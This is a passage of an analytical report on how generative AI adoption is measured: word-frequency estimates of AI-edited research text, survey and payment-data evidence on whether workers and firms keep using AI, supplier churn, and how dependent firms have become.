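Nobody can observe *m* directly, but it cannot exceed 1, so *a* is at least (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*). For the same abstracts, the estimated share altered by AI would be 36% if *m* were 80%, and 63% if *m* were 60%.

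To get closer to the true share, Holzwarth and colleagues tried word groups of different sizes, discarded unreliable results, and kept the group with the highest bound. If the group is large enough, nearly every AI-edited text contains at least one of its words, so *m* is close to 1 and the bound is close to the true share. But if the group is too large, nearly every human text also contains one of its words, leaving no gap to measure.

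They tested the procedure on simulated texts and recovered the true share to within two percentage points. This confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test the most important assumption, that human vocabulary stays the same, because the simulation held it fixed.

### The mixture method

The other main approach tries to measure what AI writing looks like instead of putting a limit on it. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats a body of text as a mixture in which a fraction *a* is machine-altered and the rest, 1 − *a*, is human writing.

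1. They collected papers from 2020, before ChatGPT existed, as samples of human writing.
2. They had a language model reduce paragraphs from human papers to outlines, then write full paragraphs from the outlines. This gave machine text with the same content.
3. For every word, they calculated how often it appears in a human sentence and in a machine sentence.
4. They found the value of *a* that makes the sentences in a new set of papers most probable.

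The mixture method estimates the share of sentences that AI changed, while the excess-word method used by Kobak and colleagues estimates the share of abstracts. If half of all authors had AI rewrite half of their sentences, the mixture method would ideally give 25% and the excess-word method 50%.

Liang and colleagues tested their method on their own mixtures containing between 0% and 25% AI text, and its estimates were off by less than 3.5 percentage points. The estimates are slightly too high when there is little AI text and too low when there is a lot. For computer science abstracts from November 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, the method estimated 2.4% AI text, which must be nearly all false positives. Simple AI proofreading raised the estimate by only about one percentage point, so the method largely misses light editing.

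The method's weak point is the machine sample, which depends on the model and instructions that researchers choose. Holzwarth and colleagues note that two teams using mixture models on computer science abstracts from early 2024 got 18% and 35%. Such a gap can easily arise because, as the arithmetic for "these" shows, a modest change in *m* changes *a* a lot.

The human sample matters too, since writers in different countries and fields had different habits before AI. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) sets out a check that estimates *a* for each group of writers twice, once against a common human baseline and once against the group's own. It then repeats both estimates on papers from 2021, when *a* should be close to zero.

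### Early estimates and an apparent plateau

The mixture method gave some of the first large estimates. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) cites an estimate that AI had substantially altered 16.9% of sentences in peer reviews for EMNLP 2023, a conference on language technology. Liang and colleagues estimated the share at 22.5% in computer science abstracts by September 2024, compared with 7.7% in mathematics.

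*The widespread adoption of large language model-assisted writing across society* (2025), a companion study by much the same team, applied the method outside universities. The team concluded that use had surged in 2023 and then stabilised. The table compares their results with those for computer science. The February 2024 figure comes from Holzwarth and colleagues' list of earlier estimates.

| Text | Earlier estimate, % of sentences | Later estimate, % of sentences |
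|---|---|---|
| Complaints to the US consumer finance regulator | 15.3 (August 2023) | 17.7 (August 2024) |
| Press releases on Newswire | 24.3 (December 2023) | 23.8 (September 2024) |
| Press releases on PRNewswire | 16.4 (December 2023) | 16.5 (September 2024) |
| United Nations press releases | 10.1 (third quarter of 2023) | 13.7 (third quarter of 2024) |
| Computer science abstracts on arXiv | 18 (February 2024) | 22.5 (September 2024) |

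"Stabilised" describes the corporate press releases well, but it fits the United Nations less well, since its figure grew by more than a third in a year. The evidence is thinner still for job adverts. Among small organisations advertising on LinkedIn, the share peaked in July 2023 at between 6% and 10%, depending on the type of job, but the data end three months later, too soon to establish a plateau. Across all employers, the figure was only 3–4%.

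The team offers several explanations for the slowdown. The organisations willing to use AI may already have adopted it, people may have become better at editing its output, or the models may have begun to write more like humans. Only the first would mean that use had really levelled off.

The last row of the table makes a real pause in corporate use the more likely explanation. If the method had simply stopped detecting text from newer models, the computer science figure should have gone flat too, but it rose over roughly the same months. This isn't conclusive, because authors may have written some of the computer science papers months before posting them, and public relations staff may edit AI text more carefully than computer scientists do. Both press-release series also end in September 2024, so they cannot show whether the pause lasted.

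### The latest estimates

AI-assisted writing in biomedical research was still increasing at the end of 2025. Holzwarth and colleagues applied their tighter method to 1.19 million open-access papers published since 2017.

| % with signs of AI writing | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 9 | 31 | 53 | 68 |
| Methods sections | 11 | 29 | 46 | 54 |
| Discussion sections | 14 | 43 | 68 | 78 |
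| Full papers | 19 | 52 | 77 | 89 |

The 31% estimate for abstracts in 2024 is more than double Kobak and colleagues' 13.5% for the same year, mainly because the newer method corrects much of the earlier underestimate. The newer method shows use rising by about 70% in a year, from 31% to 53%. Comparing the old 13.5% with the new 53% would wrongly suggest that use had quadrupled.

The 89% figure includes every paper in which AI helped with any part, and a longer paper gives authors more chances to use it. When the researchers sampled random 255-word passages from full papers, only 40% showed signs of AI in December 2025.

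Length affects other methods in the same way. In *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, Gray (2025) counted papers from 2024 that contained at least two of eight marker words, and compared the total with what the fastest growth before ChatGPT would have produced. The surplus was 12.2% of all papers when he searched full texts and 1.4% when he searched only titles and abstracts. A control search of full texts for "red", "blue" and "yellow", which there is no reason to expect AI to favour, found a surplus of 0.6%.

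A separate study that Holzwarth and colleagues cite also found continued growth. It used a different method on journals from four large publishers and estimated that AI influenced 12% of papers in 2023, 36% in 2024 and 57% in 2025. AI use in research writing was still rising when these series ended, so it easily met the test that current use should not be falling.

### When words stop tracking use

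All these estimates assume that the link between certain words and AI stays the same, but it has already shifted once. In March and April 2024, several widely read papers listed words that ChatGPT overuses. Geng and Trotta found that "delve" and "intricate" began to decline in arXiv abstracts that April, while "significant", which had attracted less attention, kept rising. They argue that authors had started to remove the notorious words. A new model could hardly have caused the drop, because OpenAI did not release GPT-4o until May. Tracking "delve" alone would have made it look as if researchers were giving up AI.

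Models also change. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) measures AI text using word frequencies that Liang's team calculated from abstracts written before November 2023 and machine paraphrases of them. That sample misses patterns found only in newer models' text. Holzwarth and colleagues don't need machine samples, but their list of 379 marker words comes from 2024 abstracts, so it also misses words that have become common in AI text since then.

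Both of these changes hide AI use, so they can make adoption seem to level off while it is still growing, but they can't create a false rise. Borrowed vocabulary can make AI use look more common than it is, because people who read a lot of AI text may start writing "crucial" themselves, and neither method can distinguish their writing from that of chatbot users. Kobak and colleagues suspect this effect is small and slow.

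A rough calculation shows how much people who borrow AI's marker words in their own writing could inflate estimates of AI use. In one version of Holzwarth and colleagues' analysis, 95% of full papers in 2025 contained at least one marker word, and the estimate of AI use was 68%. Those figures imply that the analysis expected about 84% of papers to contain one without AI. If borrowing had raised that share to 90%, the estimate would fall to 50%. A six-point rise is plausible, since a typical paper runs to 5,000 words and needs only one marker word to count. Abstracts, at about 250 words, are less affected by this problem, and their figures rose just as steadily.

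Borrowing is unlikely to explain most of the rise. The rise began in early 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, and academic word choice normally changes slowly. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examined 44 years of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction. Paper length, use of the passive voice and how often authors referred to themselves had all been changing for decades, but word choice had long been stable before language models arrived. Longer papers are therefore not in themselves a sign of AI use.

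AI detectors, which try to classify individual texts, are a worse guide to adoption than word frequencies. In *Who Gets Seen in the Age of AI?*, Khan, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) ran a detector called Binoculars on computer science articles. The probability that it flagged an article as AI-written was 0.50 before ChatGPT's release and about 0.60 after. Geng and Trotta ran the same detector on arXiv abstracts and found no change over time, even though the vocabulary had clearly shifted.

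### What text shows and what it leaves out

Researchers can estimate AI use from the text itself, without relying on writers to disclose it. Liang and colleagues read 200 computer science papers posted in February 2024 and found two that disclosed using a language model, although AI had altered about 18% of the sentences in computer science abstracts by then. The same approach can reveal AI use that students are reluctant to admit. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes a study by Mak and Walasek of 4,820 student reports from 2016 to 2025. After ChatGPT appeared, the reports' vocabulary and formality shifted and their tone became more positive. When the researchers had a GPT model rewrite older reports, several of the same changes appeared.

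Researchers can also apply a new method to old texts. Holzwarth and colleagues could recalculate every year since 2023 in the same way, so their series has no break. When the Census Bureau reworded its survey question, it could not go back and ask firms the new version in 2024.

But many uses of AI leave no trace in the published text. Among the design students in Milan whom Broadbent surveyed in autumn 2025, 75% used generative AI to find information and 68% to generate ideas, which need not change the wording of the work they handed in. Using AI to write computer code or summarise articles also leaves little trace in prose. Those who do use AI text often rework it, and 86% of the students said they edited the output most of the time or always. *Return of the solo author* (2026), which uses the mixture method to study who writes papers alone, warns that the method can miss AI help with drafting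 and analysis.

Differences between countries are hard to interpret for the same reason. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that authors used AI in 85% of South Korean papers in 2025 and 28% of British ones. Authors who work in a second language have more to gain from AI, but native speakers may also be better at spotting and removing the words it overuses.

Both methods describe a body of text as a whole, so they cannot show whether a particular author who used AI in 2024 still did so in 2025. They also detect changes late. A paper published in December 2025 may have been written the previous spring, and US patent applications stay confidential for 18 months. If researchers were part of the fall in work use that the RPS recorded in August 2026, their papers may not show it until well into 2027.

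## Finding out whether users stay

If 60% of workers use generative AI one year and 60% use it the next, the users could be the same people, or many could have stopped using it while others started. Surveys usually publish only totals, which cannot distinguish these cases. To measure retention, the share of users who still use the technology after a given time, researchers have to follow the same people or firms over time.

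### Two ways to reach 60%

If 3% of non-users start using the technology each quarter and 2% of users stop, use settles at 0.03/0.05, or 60%, by the formula given earlier, *e*/(*e* + *x*). It also settles at 60% if 15% of non-users start and 10% of users stop (0.15/0.25). The average spell of use lasts 1/*x* quarters, which is 50 quarters in the first case and 10 in the second.

| | Slow turnover | Fast turnover |
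|---|---|---|
| Non-users who start each quarter, % | 3 | 15 |
| Users who stop each quarter, % | 2 | 10 |
| Level at which use settles, % | 60 | 60 |
| Average spell of use, quarters | 50 | 10 |
| Use one year after launch, % | 11 | 41 |
| Use three years after launch, % | 28 | 58 |
| Users who stay throughout a given year, % | 92 | 66 |

The technology that people abandon five times as readily grows much faster because its gap between current use and the 60% ceiling closes more quickly. The gap shrinks each quarter by *e* + *x*, which is 25% with fast turnover and 5% with slow turnover. Someone who saw only the adoption rates after three years would therefore think the technology with faster turnover was more successful. A rising adoption rate shows that more people are starting than stopping, but it doesn't show how long they stay.

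Turnover matters most when something discourages new users. If the entry rate halved once use had reached 60%, use of both technologies would eventually fall to 43%. After one year, it would be 58% for the technology with slow turnover and 51% for the one with fast turnover.

The average length of use can also mislead, because people differ in how long they stay. If half of new users quit after one quarter and the other half stay for 19, the average is again ten quarters. But the long-stayers would make up 95% of users at any moment, since each is counted for 19 times as long. A technology can therefore lose half its newcomers quickly and still have a stable core of users, so retention studies should report exit rates for new and established users separately.

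### American workers in the Gallup panel

Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, used Gallup's panel of American employees to track how the same people's use of AI changed between 2023 and early 2026. The data cover 33,743 workers, 63% of whom answered at least twice. The paper defines frequent users as those who use AI daily or a few times a week, and occasional users as those who use it a few times a month or a few times a year. The "never" group includes people who use it once a year or less.

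| Use in one survey | Frequent in the next, % | Occasional in the next, % | Never in the next, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 77.3 | 15.5 | 7.1 |
| Occasional | 27.9 | 54.6 | 17.5 |
| Never | 8.4 | 16.2 | 75.4 |

Frequent users were less than half as likely to stop as occasional users, but nearly a quarter of frequent users had cut back or stopped by the next survey. Among workers who answered more than once, 43% changed category at some point, so there was a lot of movement in both directions even though Gallup's headline rate rose smoothly.

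The paper also gives a "cessation rate" of 5.5%, which is easy to mistake for the share of users who stopped. It is a share of all 46,067 pairs of consecutive answers, including those from people who were not using AI to begin with and so could not stop. The share of users who stopped can be worked out from the other figures:

1. Adoptions made up 13.5% of all pairs, and 24.6% of non-users adopted AI (16.2% + 8.4%).
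2. Non-users must therefore account for about 55% of the pairs (13.5/24.6), and users for the other 45%.
3. If stopping accounts for 5.5% of all pairs, about 12% of users stopped between one survey and the next (5.5/45).

This 12% is not a yearly rate, because the table pools yearly and quarterly intervals. Gallup asked about AI once a year until the second quarter of 2025 and every quarter after that. If every interval were a quarter and nobody came back, a 12% loss would amount to 40% a year. More than half of the pairs are a quarter apart, so the difference matters. Separate tables for the yearly and quarterly pairs would solve the problem.

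Some of the people counted as having stopped probably didn't. A daily user who reports almost no use three months later may have changed jobs, since the question is about AI "in your role", but may also have ticked the wrong box or decided that a spelling checker doesn't count as AI. Someone who goes from using AI three times a year to once a year also counts as having stopped. Other people stop for a while and return, and the table counts their return as an adoption. These problems inflate both the entry rate and the exit rate.

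If non-users started at a rate of 24.6% and users stopped at a rate of 12%, use would settle at about 67%, compared with roughly 48% in the panel in early 2026. This estimate indicates the direction of change but is not a forecast, because the rates combine different intervals and contain errors. Use can still grow despite fairly heavy losses, as long as non-users keep starting at twice the rate at which users stop.

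Makridis concludes that growth after 2024 came mainly from occasional users becoming frequent ones. About one in five occasional users had done so by the 2024 survey, one in three by the second quarter of 2025, and about one in four by early 2026. Makridis adds that the supply of new adopters had largely levelled off by mid-2025.

Newcomers seem to have mattered more than that suggests. Between the second quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, frequent use rose from 19.0% to 27.4% of workers, while occasional use stayed near 20%. If existing occasional users had supplied all of the growth, their group would have shrunk by eight points, so people who had not been using AI must have refilled it. Some non-users also went straight to frequent use. Only 8.4% did so between surveys, but non-users were by far the largest group, and by the shares worked out above they supplied about two-fifths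 of all new frequent users. (A few of them may have been occasional users for part of a year between surveys.)

The growth in frequent use helps retention, but its direct effect is small. If frequent and occasional users had kept stopping at the rates in the table, the shift toward frequent use between 2024 and early 2026 would have lowered the overall exit rate from 13.0% to 11.6%. A larger drop would require people within each group to become less likely to stop.

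Some of this use may also depend on employers. Workers who said their organisation had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI frequently than similar workers who did not. Firms whose staff are already keen on AI may be quicker to write a strategy. But if the strategy itself encourages use, some frequent users might stop when their employer loses interest or they move to another firm.

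### What small firms keep paying for

Payment records are more reliable than people's memories of their habits. JPMorganChase's count of adopters doesn't fall when a firm stops paying, but the bank also looked at how regularly small firms paid for AI. It calls a firm a consistent user in a given year if the firm paid in at least half of the months in which the bank observed it, or if its yearly AI spending was in the top tenth. It calls other paying firms sporadic users.

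| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent users per sporadic user | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Consistent users, % of paying firms | 62 | 57 | 55 | 58 | 63 |
| Generative AI customers making 12 or more payments, % | 3.7 | 8.2 | 12.2 | 28.3 | 30.8 |

The ratio makes the recovery look larger than it was. In the second row, which converts the ratio to shares, consistent users rose from 55% of paying firms in 2023 to 63% in 2025, about the same as in 2021. The researchers attribute the dip to the many firms that tried generative AI after ChatGPT's release without committing to it.

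The definition could also explain part of the dip. A firm that subscribed in October and paid every month after that would have paid in only three months of that year, so it would usually count as sporadic. Rapid adoption therefore lowers the ratio even if every new customer stays. The share of small firms paying for generative AI rose from 0.6% in 2022 to 3.8% in 2023, so late starters must have been common that year.

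The same reasoning makes the later recovery more convincing. The share of firms paying for generative AI nearly doubled again in 2025, from 6.3% to 12.0%. That should have lowered the ratio, but the ratio rose. Late starters may also explain why the share making at least 12 payments grew so little that year. Close to half of 2025's customers must have been new, and a firm with a single monthly subscription could make 12 payments only if it started in January.

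None of these figures is a retention rate, because each year's figures cover a different set of firms. A firm that paid from January to June and then cancelled for good counts as consistent, while one that bought an annual plan and used it every day counts as sporadic unless the plan was expensive. Researchers would get much better evidence from the same bank records if they took every firm that first paid in, say, March 2024 and reported how many were still paying 6, 12 and 18 months later.

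Spending by long-standing customers offers some evidence that users stay, but it has a similar weakness. JPMorganChase found that median monthly spending rose from about $50 to about $90 by 2025 among firms that first paid for AI in 2019, and from about $20 to $29 among those that started in 2024. The medians probably cover only firms that were still paying. If five firms spend $20, $30, $50, $80 and $100 a month and the two smallest spenders cancel, the median rises from $50 to $80 without any firm spending more.

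Ramp, the corporate card company, has published something closer to a retention rate. According to its *Are we in an AI bubble?* (2025), barely half of the companies that subscribed to an AI product in 2022 were still subscribed at the end of that year, compared with over 80% in 2024. These figures cover AI products in general rather than one supplier. They don't measure the share that stays for a full year, because companies that subscribed in November had to stay only a few weeks to be counted as retained. Ramp's customers are also keener on technology than the average American firm.

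### Households and their browsers

In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) tracked web browsing on home computers in more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. Software on each computer recorded every site visited and the time spent there, so the data do not depend on what people remember or admit.

The share of households that had ever visited ChatGPT rose from 9.3% at the end of 2023 to 16.3% a year later, while ChatGPT's share of all browsing time rose from 0.14% to 0.40%. Dividing the second share by the first gives an increase of about 63% in browsing time per household that had ever used ChatGPT. This figure should have fallen if most households had tried it once and left, but a small number of very heavy users could still produce the rise.

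The researchers chose to count ever-use because a household that stops visiting ChatGPT's website may have moved to the phone app or another chatbot, which their data would not show. That choice is sensible for studying who adopts, but it means their main measure cannot fall. The records identify each household month by month, so they would allow a retention estimate. The estimate would count some households as lost that had only changed devices, so it would give a lower limit on the share that stayed.

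### Customers lost by OpenAI and Anthropic

Churn is the share of customers a company loses in a given period. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, each lost around 4% of their business customers per month in early 2026. If a group of customers shrank by 4% every month, 61% would be left after a year (0.96¹²).

The yearly figure is probably too high even for a single company, because new customers usually leave faster than established ones. Suppose a fifth of customers are new and cancel at 12% a month, while the rest cancel at 2%. The average monthly rate is 4%, but over a year 33% of all these customers would leave, and only 22% of the established ones would. The monthly rate is also consistent with the year-end retention of over 80% that Ramp found for 2024. A company that subscribed in the middle of the year and had a 4%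 chance of cancelling each month would have a 78% chance of still being subscribed at the end of the year.

A supplier's churn rate can overstate how many firms stop using generative AI, because many firms pay more than one supplier. About 79% of Anthropic's business customers also paid OpenAI. Of the businesses in Ramp's data, 16% paid both companies, up from 8% a year earlier. Since 35.9% paid OpenAI, about 45% of OpenAI's customers also paid Anthropic.

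These overlaps can be used to estimate roughly how many firms that cancel end up paying neither company. If customers who cancel are as likely as others to have both subscriptions, only 21% of those leaving Anthropic stop paying both, or 0.8% of its customers a month. The annual rate is then about 10% rather than 39% for Anthropic, and about 23% for OpenAI. Some of these firms will have moved to Google or to free tools, which would lower the true exit rate. But firms with a single subscription may be less committed and more likely to cancel, which would raise it.

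Ramp rules out switching as the reason for Anthropic's growth because OpenAI's churn was no higher than Anthropic's, but equal churn rates don't establish that. In January 2026, Anthropic's share of businesses rose from 16.7% to 19.5%. Because it also lost 0.7 points to cancellations, it must have gained about 3.5 points of new customers. OpenAI lost about 1.5 points to cancellations, so customers leaving OpenAI could have made up to two-fifths of Anthropic's new business. The high overlap between the two companies' customers is better evidence that most firms were adding a supplier rather than switching.

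Later figures also show one supplier losing customers while AI overall gained them. In Ramp's *Business Spending Report* (2026), OpenAI's share fell from 36.8% to 35.2% over the first months of the year as Anthropic's rose to 30.6%, and the share of businesses paying for any AI reached a record. Ramp (2026) attributed the movement between suppliers to the ease of switching, changes in billing and customers' reactions to the companies' policies, none of which is a reason to stop using AI.

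A firm can cancel its chatbot subscription and still use more generative AI than before. In 2025, Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian told The Information, a technology news site, that more companies were dropping subscriptions such as ChatGPT. Payments for direct access to the underlying models, which firms build into their own software, were still rising.

Retention looks worse when it is measured for a narrower product. In an investor's blog post, *the ai colander*, Tunguz (2026) estimates that individual AI models keep between just under 10% and about 40% of their customers to the fifth month, compared with roughly 90% for business software. This comparison understates how many customers keep using AI, because someone who switches to a newer model from the same company counts as lost to the old one.

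Payment data could better show whether firms keep using AI if analysts counted a firm as having quit only when it stopped paying every AI supplier and did not resume within, say, six months. This measure could still miscount firms that continue to use AI but pay with a different card, rely on free tools, or get AI as part of an office software package.

### People who pull back

Some users become more reluctant with experience. WRKdefined, a podcast network, summarises a study of more than 1,000 Americans, who were surveyed in six waves over ten months. They became less willing to hand tasks to AI and to share information with it. The decline was clearest for personally meaningful activities, while willingness to use AI for professional writing stayed fairly stable.

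The description matches a panel run by the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien, a German research institute. The panel had six waves between September 2024 and July 2025, according to *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage* by Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues. Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation* reports 1,007 participants in the first wave and 434 in the last, so 57% had dropped out of the panel.

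Losing so many participants can lower average willingness even if nobody has changed their mind. If enthusiasts left the panel sooner than sceptics, the average would fall because sceptics would make up more of those remaining. Comparing each person only with their own earlier answers avoids this problem. Drop-out also does not easily explain why willingness fell for personal tasks but hardly moved for professional writing, since losing enthusiasts should have lowered both. The difference between the two kinds of task is therefore more believable than the size of either change.

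Willingness to use generative AI also differs from actual use. Over roughly the same months, overall use in the RPS rose by about ten percentage points. Both results can be right if people were still taking up the technology while learning which tasks they would rather do themselves. A person might stop asking a chatbot to write birthday messages but keep using it for work emails. A count of tasks per user would show that change, but an adoption rate would not.

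People who have cut back give reasons that fit this explanation. PYMNTS, a trade publication on payments and commerce, reports that 42% of personal users who had reduced their use preferred to do the tasks themselves. Another 33% had found the tools less useful than expected, 23% cited poor results, and 19% cited privacy or security. Better models might win back people who were disappointed with the results but would do little to win back those who prefer to do the tasks themselves. These percentages describe only the people who cut back, so they don't show how common cutting back is.

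Evidence on firms that drop AI projects is much weaker. The best-known figure, that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail, comes from a 2025 report by Project NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Makridis explains that the 95% are organisations that reported no measurable financial return from generative AI, which does not mean they abandoned it. Project NANDA reviewed more than 300 publicly announced projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences, so its sample does not represent firms in general.

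The report found that many pilots never became part of everyday operations. This is evidence of difficulty, but a count of cancelled pilots would overstate how many firms give up the technology. A company that tests ten uses of AI and drops eight has an 80% project failure rate but still uses AI. To measure how many firms stop using AI, researchers would have to survey the same firms again and ask whether they still use it at all.

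## Judging how hard the technology would be to give up

Retention measures whether people keep using a tool while it is available and cheap, but not what they would lose without it. That loss depends on how much of their work relies on the technology and how much rebuilding, relearning or rehiring they would need to do the work another way.

### How much work passes through AI

Most American firms that use AI use it in only a few business functions. The Census Bureau asked firms about 15 functions in winter 2025–26, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of adopting firms used AI in three or fewer. The most common were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%), while production and distribution were among the least common. In 65% of firms, workers used AI for three or fewer tasks.

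The number of functions in which a firm uses AI is a rough guide to dependence, because a translation agency that uses AI only to translate might not survive without it. Whether staff still do the tasks is more informative, because if they do, the firm keeps the knowledge of how to do them without AI. About 66% of firms used AI solely to help with tasks that people still did. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 71% of firms that had replaced tasks with AI had replaced only a small number.

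Bick and colleagues looked for the same pattern among workers. They showed nearly 14,000 people the ten tasks listed as most important for their occupation in a US government-sponsored database. People ticked the tasks they performed, 4.7 on average, and users of generative AI then ticked those it regularly helped with. The table gives the share of occupations and tasks in which use passed each of three levels between August 2025 and May 2026.

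| Share of workers using generative AI | % of occupations | % of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20% | over 80 | over 40 |
| More than 50% | 40 | 2.8 |
| More than 70% | about 15 | 0 |

The researchers call this "widespread but shallow". Among computer and information research scientists, 87.3% used generative AI for their jobs, but the highest rate for any single task was 61.3%, for reading documents to gather technical information. An occupation can have a high rate even when none of its tasks does. If 30% of workers used AI for each of five tasks, choosing independently for each task, 83% would use it for at least one (1 − 0.7⁵). Yet 70% of workers would still do any given task without AI, so the other 30% presumably could too.

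Workers who use generative AI have not spent more time on it either. Their average weekly hours of use stayed flat from November 2024 to May 2026. By the test set out at the start, this suggests that use has not deepened, but the average could hide some deepening because it covers different people at each date. The share of workers using the technology rose from 31% to 45%, so at least three in ten of the later users were new. If users averaged five hours a week in 2024 and the newcomers average three, the established users would have to average 5.9 hours for the overall figure to stay at five.

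Yotzov and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of the senior executives they surveyed used AI in a typical week, for an average of 1.5 hours, or about 4% of a 40-hour week. This light use is weak evidence of how much their firms depend on AI, because other employees answer customers' emails and write the software.

British firms report limited use of AI. In June 2026, the ONS found that only 10% of AI-using businesses with ten or more employees used it extensively. The average AI-using business had 1.6 types of AI technology, up from 1.4 in late 2023. Larger American companies seem to have gone further. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) scored the companies in the main US share index and found that in 2025, 21% had integrated AI deeply into their processes or used it to produce goods and deliver services. A narrower measure of deep adoption rose from 1% in 2022 to 5.7%.

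### Effects on jobs, pay and output

Heavy dependence should eventually change how much a firm produces or how many people it employs. So far, few firms report either. More than 90% of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and about the same share saw no effect on productivity. In the Census data, 2% of firms had made AI-related job cuts.

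The most careful test of how chatbots affect pay comes from Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 occupations where chatbots seemed most useful, including software developers, journalists and office clerks. They then linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours.

The researchers compared changes in pay rather than pay levels, because ambitious people might both earn more and try chatbots sooner. If pay rose 6% after ChatGPT's release for both users and similar non-users, the estimated effect is zero, even if users already earned more. The estimates for earnings and hours were close to zero and precise enough to rule out average effects above 2%. Even daily users and people who reported large time savings showed no gain. The records end in December 2024 and so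 don't cover the effects of anything released since.

Work was changing even though these averages were flat. About 8% of chatbot users whose employers did nothing to promote the technology had taken on entirely new tasks because of it, compared with 17% of those whose employers did promote it. Some of these tasks involved checking AI output or fitting the tools into existing procedures.

American evidence also shows no large overall effect on employment, though researchers disagree about particular groups. The Federal Reserve (2026) found no significant effect in job postings, but added that hiring elsewhere could offset losses in some occupations. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) lists one study that associates AI with rising employment and another that finds less early-career hiring, a trend that may have begun before ChatGPT. A Ramp study of 21,559 firms found that heavy adopters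 increased their headcount by 10% in two years, but TechInformed (2026) notes that those firms were already growing faster than others.

Null results for pay and employment are better evidence about who has gained from AI than about how easily people could do without it. In Denmark, 85% of chatbot users spent the time they saved on other work. If the chatbots vanished, that work would suffer even though nobody's pay or recorded hours had changed.

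### Easy to drop, or slow to reorganise?

The simplest explanation for shallow use is that AI is convenient but not essential. People use it to polish an email or summarise a report, and if it became expensive or unpopular they would go back to doing these things themselves. Firms have changed little about how they work to accommodate it, so they could stop using it without much disruption.

The other explanation is that important technologies usually look like this in their early years. A general-purpose technology, such as steam power, electricity or computing, is one that many industries can use in many ways. It often brings large gains only after firms have reorganised their work, which takes time and money.

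Electric motors in factories are the standard example. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to each machine. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. They saved some fuel, but the factory worked much as before. The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own small motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. According to the blog IP Carrier (2026), electricity had no measurable effect on the economy until the early 1920s, 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station.

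The history also shows that a technology becomes hard to give up once work has been reorganized around it. A factory owner who had only swapped the engine could have swapped it back, but one who had built a new factory around small motors would have had to rebuild it. On this analogy, a firm whose staff paste drafts into a chatbot could still go back, because it has added a tool without reorganizing its work.

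People compare generative AI to electricity because electricity succeeded, which weakens the comparison. Plenty of other technologies had small effects in their first few years and then disappeared, but people don't cite them as precedents. The argument also allows for a lag of 40 years, so it is almost impossible to refute in the meantime. We would expect small effects after four years whether generative AI lasts or disappears, so we need other evidence to tell which is more likely.

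| What to observe | If AI is easy to drop | If firms are reorganising slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Number of functions using AI in the same firms | Stays at about three | Keeps rising |
| Spending on training and new procedures | Stays low or fades | Rises before results improve |
| Hours and tasks among established users | Flat | Rising |
| Profits of the same firm over time | Little change | Fall, then rise |
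| Work during a long outage | Carries on | Backlogs build up |

The test in the last row would be the most direct, and it needs no new technology or law. A firm could switch off its AI tools for two weeks in a few randomly chosen teams and compare their output with the other teams' output.

Evidence on the other rows is incomplete but suggests slow reorganisation. Bick and colleagues found that people who had already been using generative AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in similar jobs. Early users may simply be keener, so the researchers also looked at people whose other tasks were ones that many workers use AI for. When a person's use of AI on other tasks was ten points higher, their use on the task in question was five to seven points higher. This suggests that people apply what they learn on one task to the next, provided that keen users do not also seek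 out jobs with more AI-friendly tasks.

OpenAI's own figures are consistent with this. Chatterji, Holtz and Rakholia, who all have ties to OpenAI, found in *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) that use of the company's business product grew through March 2026 partly because existing customers used it more. OpenAI's earlier report, *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), said that messages per worker rose 30% in a year, that total messages grew about eightfold, and that paid seats grew about ninefold. If the three figures cover the same period, the number of active workers grew only about sixfold (8/1.3), so many of the new seats went unused.

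Profits fit a J-curve, in which investment depresses results before improving them. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* found that companies in the early stages of integration were 1–3% less profitable than non-adopters, while those that had embedded AI deeply were about 6% more profitable. But successful companies can better afford to experiment, and the study found no significant link between deep integration and productivity when it compared each firm with itself over time. The profit pattern is therefore weak evidence that AI caused the higher profits.

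Spending patterns show how far reorganisation still has to go. Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, examined tokens, the fragments of words by which suppliers measure and bill for AI use. Sunday's share of business tokens fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as its share of ordinary card payments. Software running around the clock would produce about 14% of its tokens on a Sunday. Employees apparently still start and supervise most of the work, so they would at least be present to take it over. (An AI system that answers customers would also be quiet on Sundays if the customers were, so some unattended use may be missing from this estimate.)

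### What ties users in

AI is hardest to give up when a firm has built it into its own software or procedures. Customer service is the clearest recent case. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that customer support's share of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. A firm that has let its support staff go cannot restore the old service just by cancelling a subscription. Engineering teams still made up 72% of the spending, and they would find it easier to go back, at least while they employ people who can write the code themselves.

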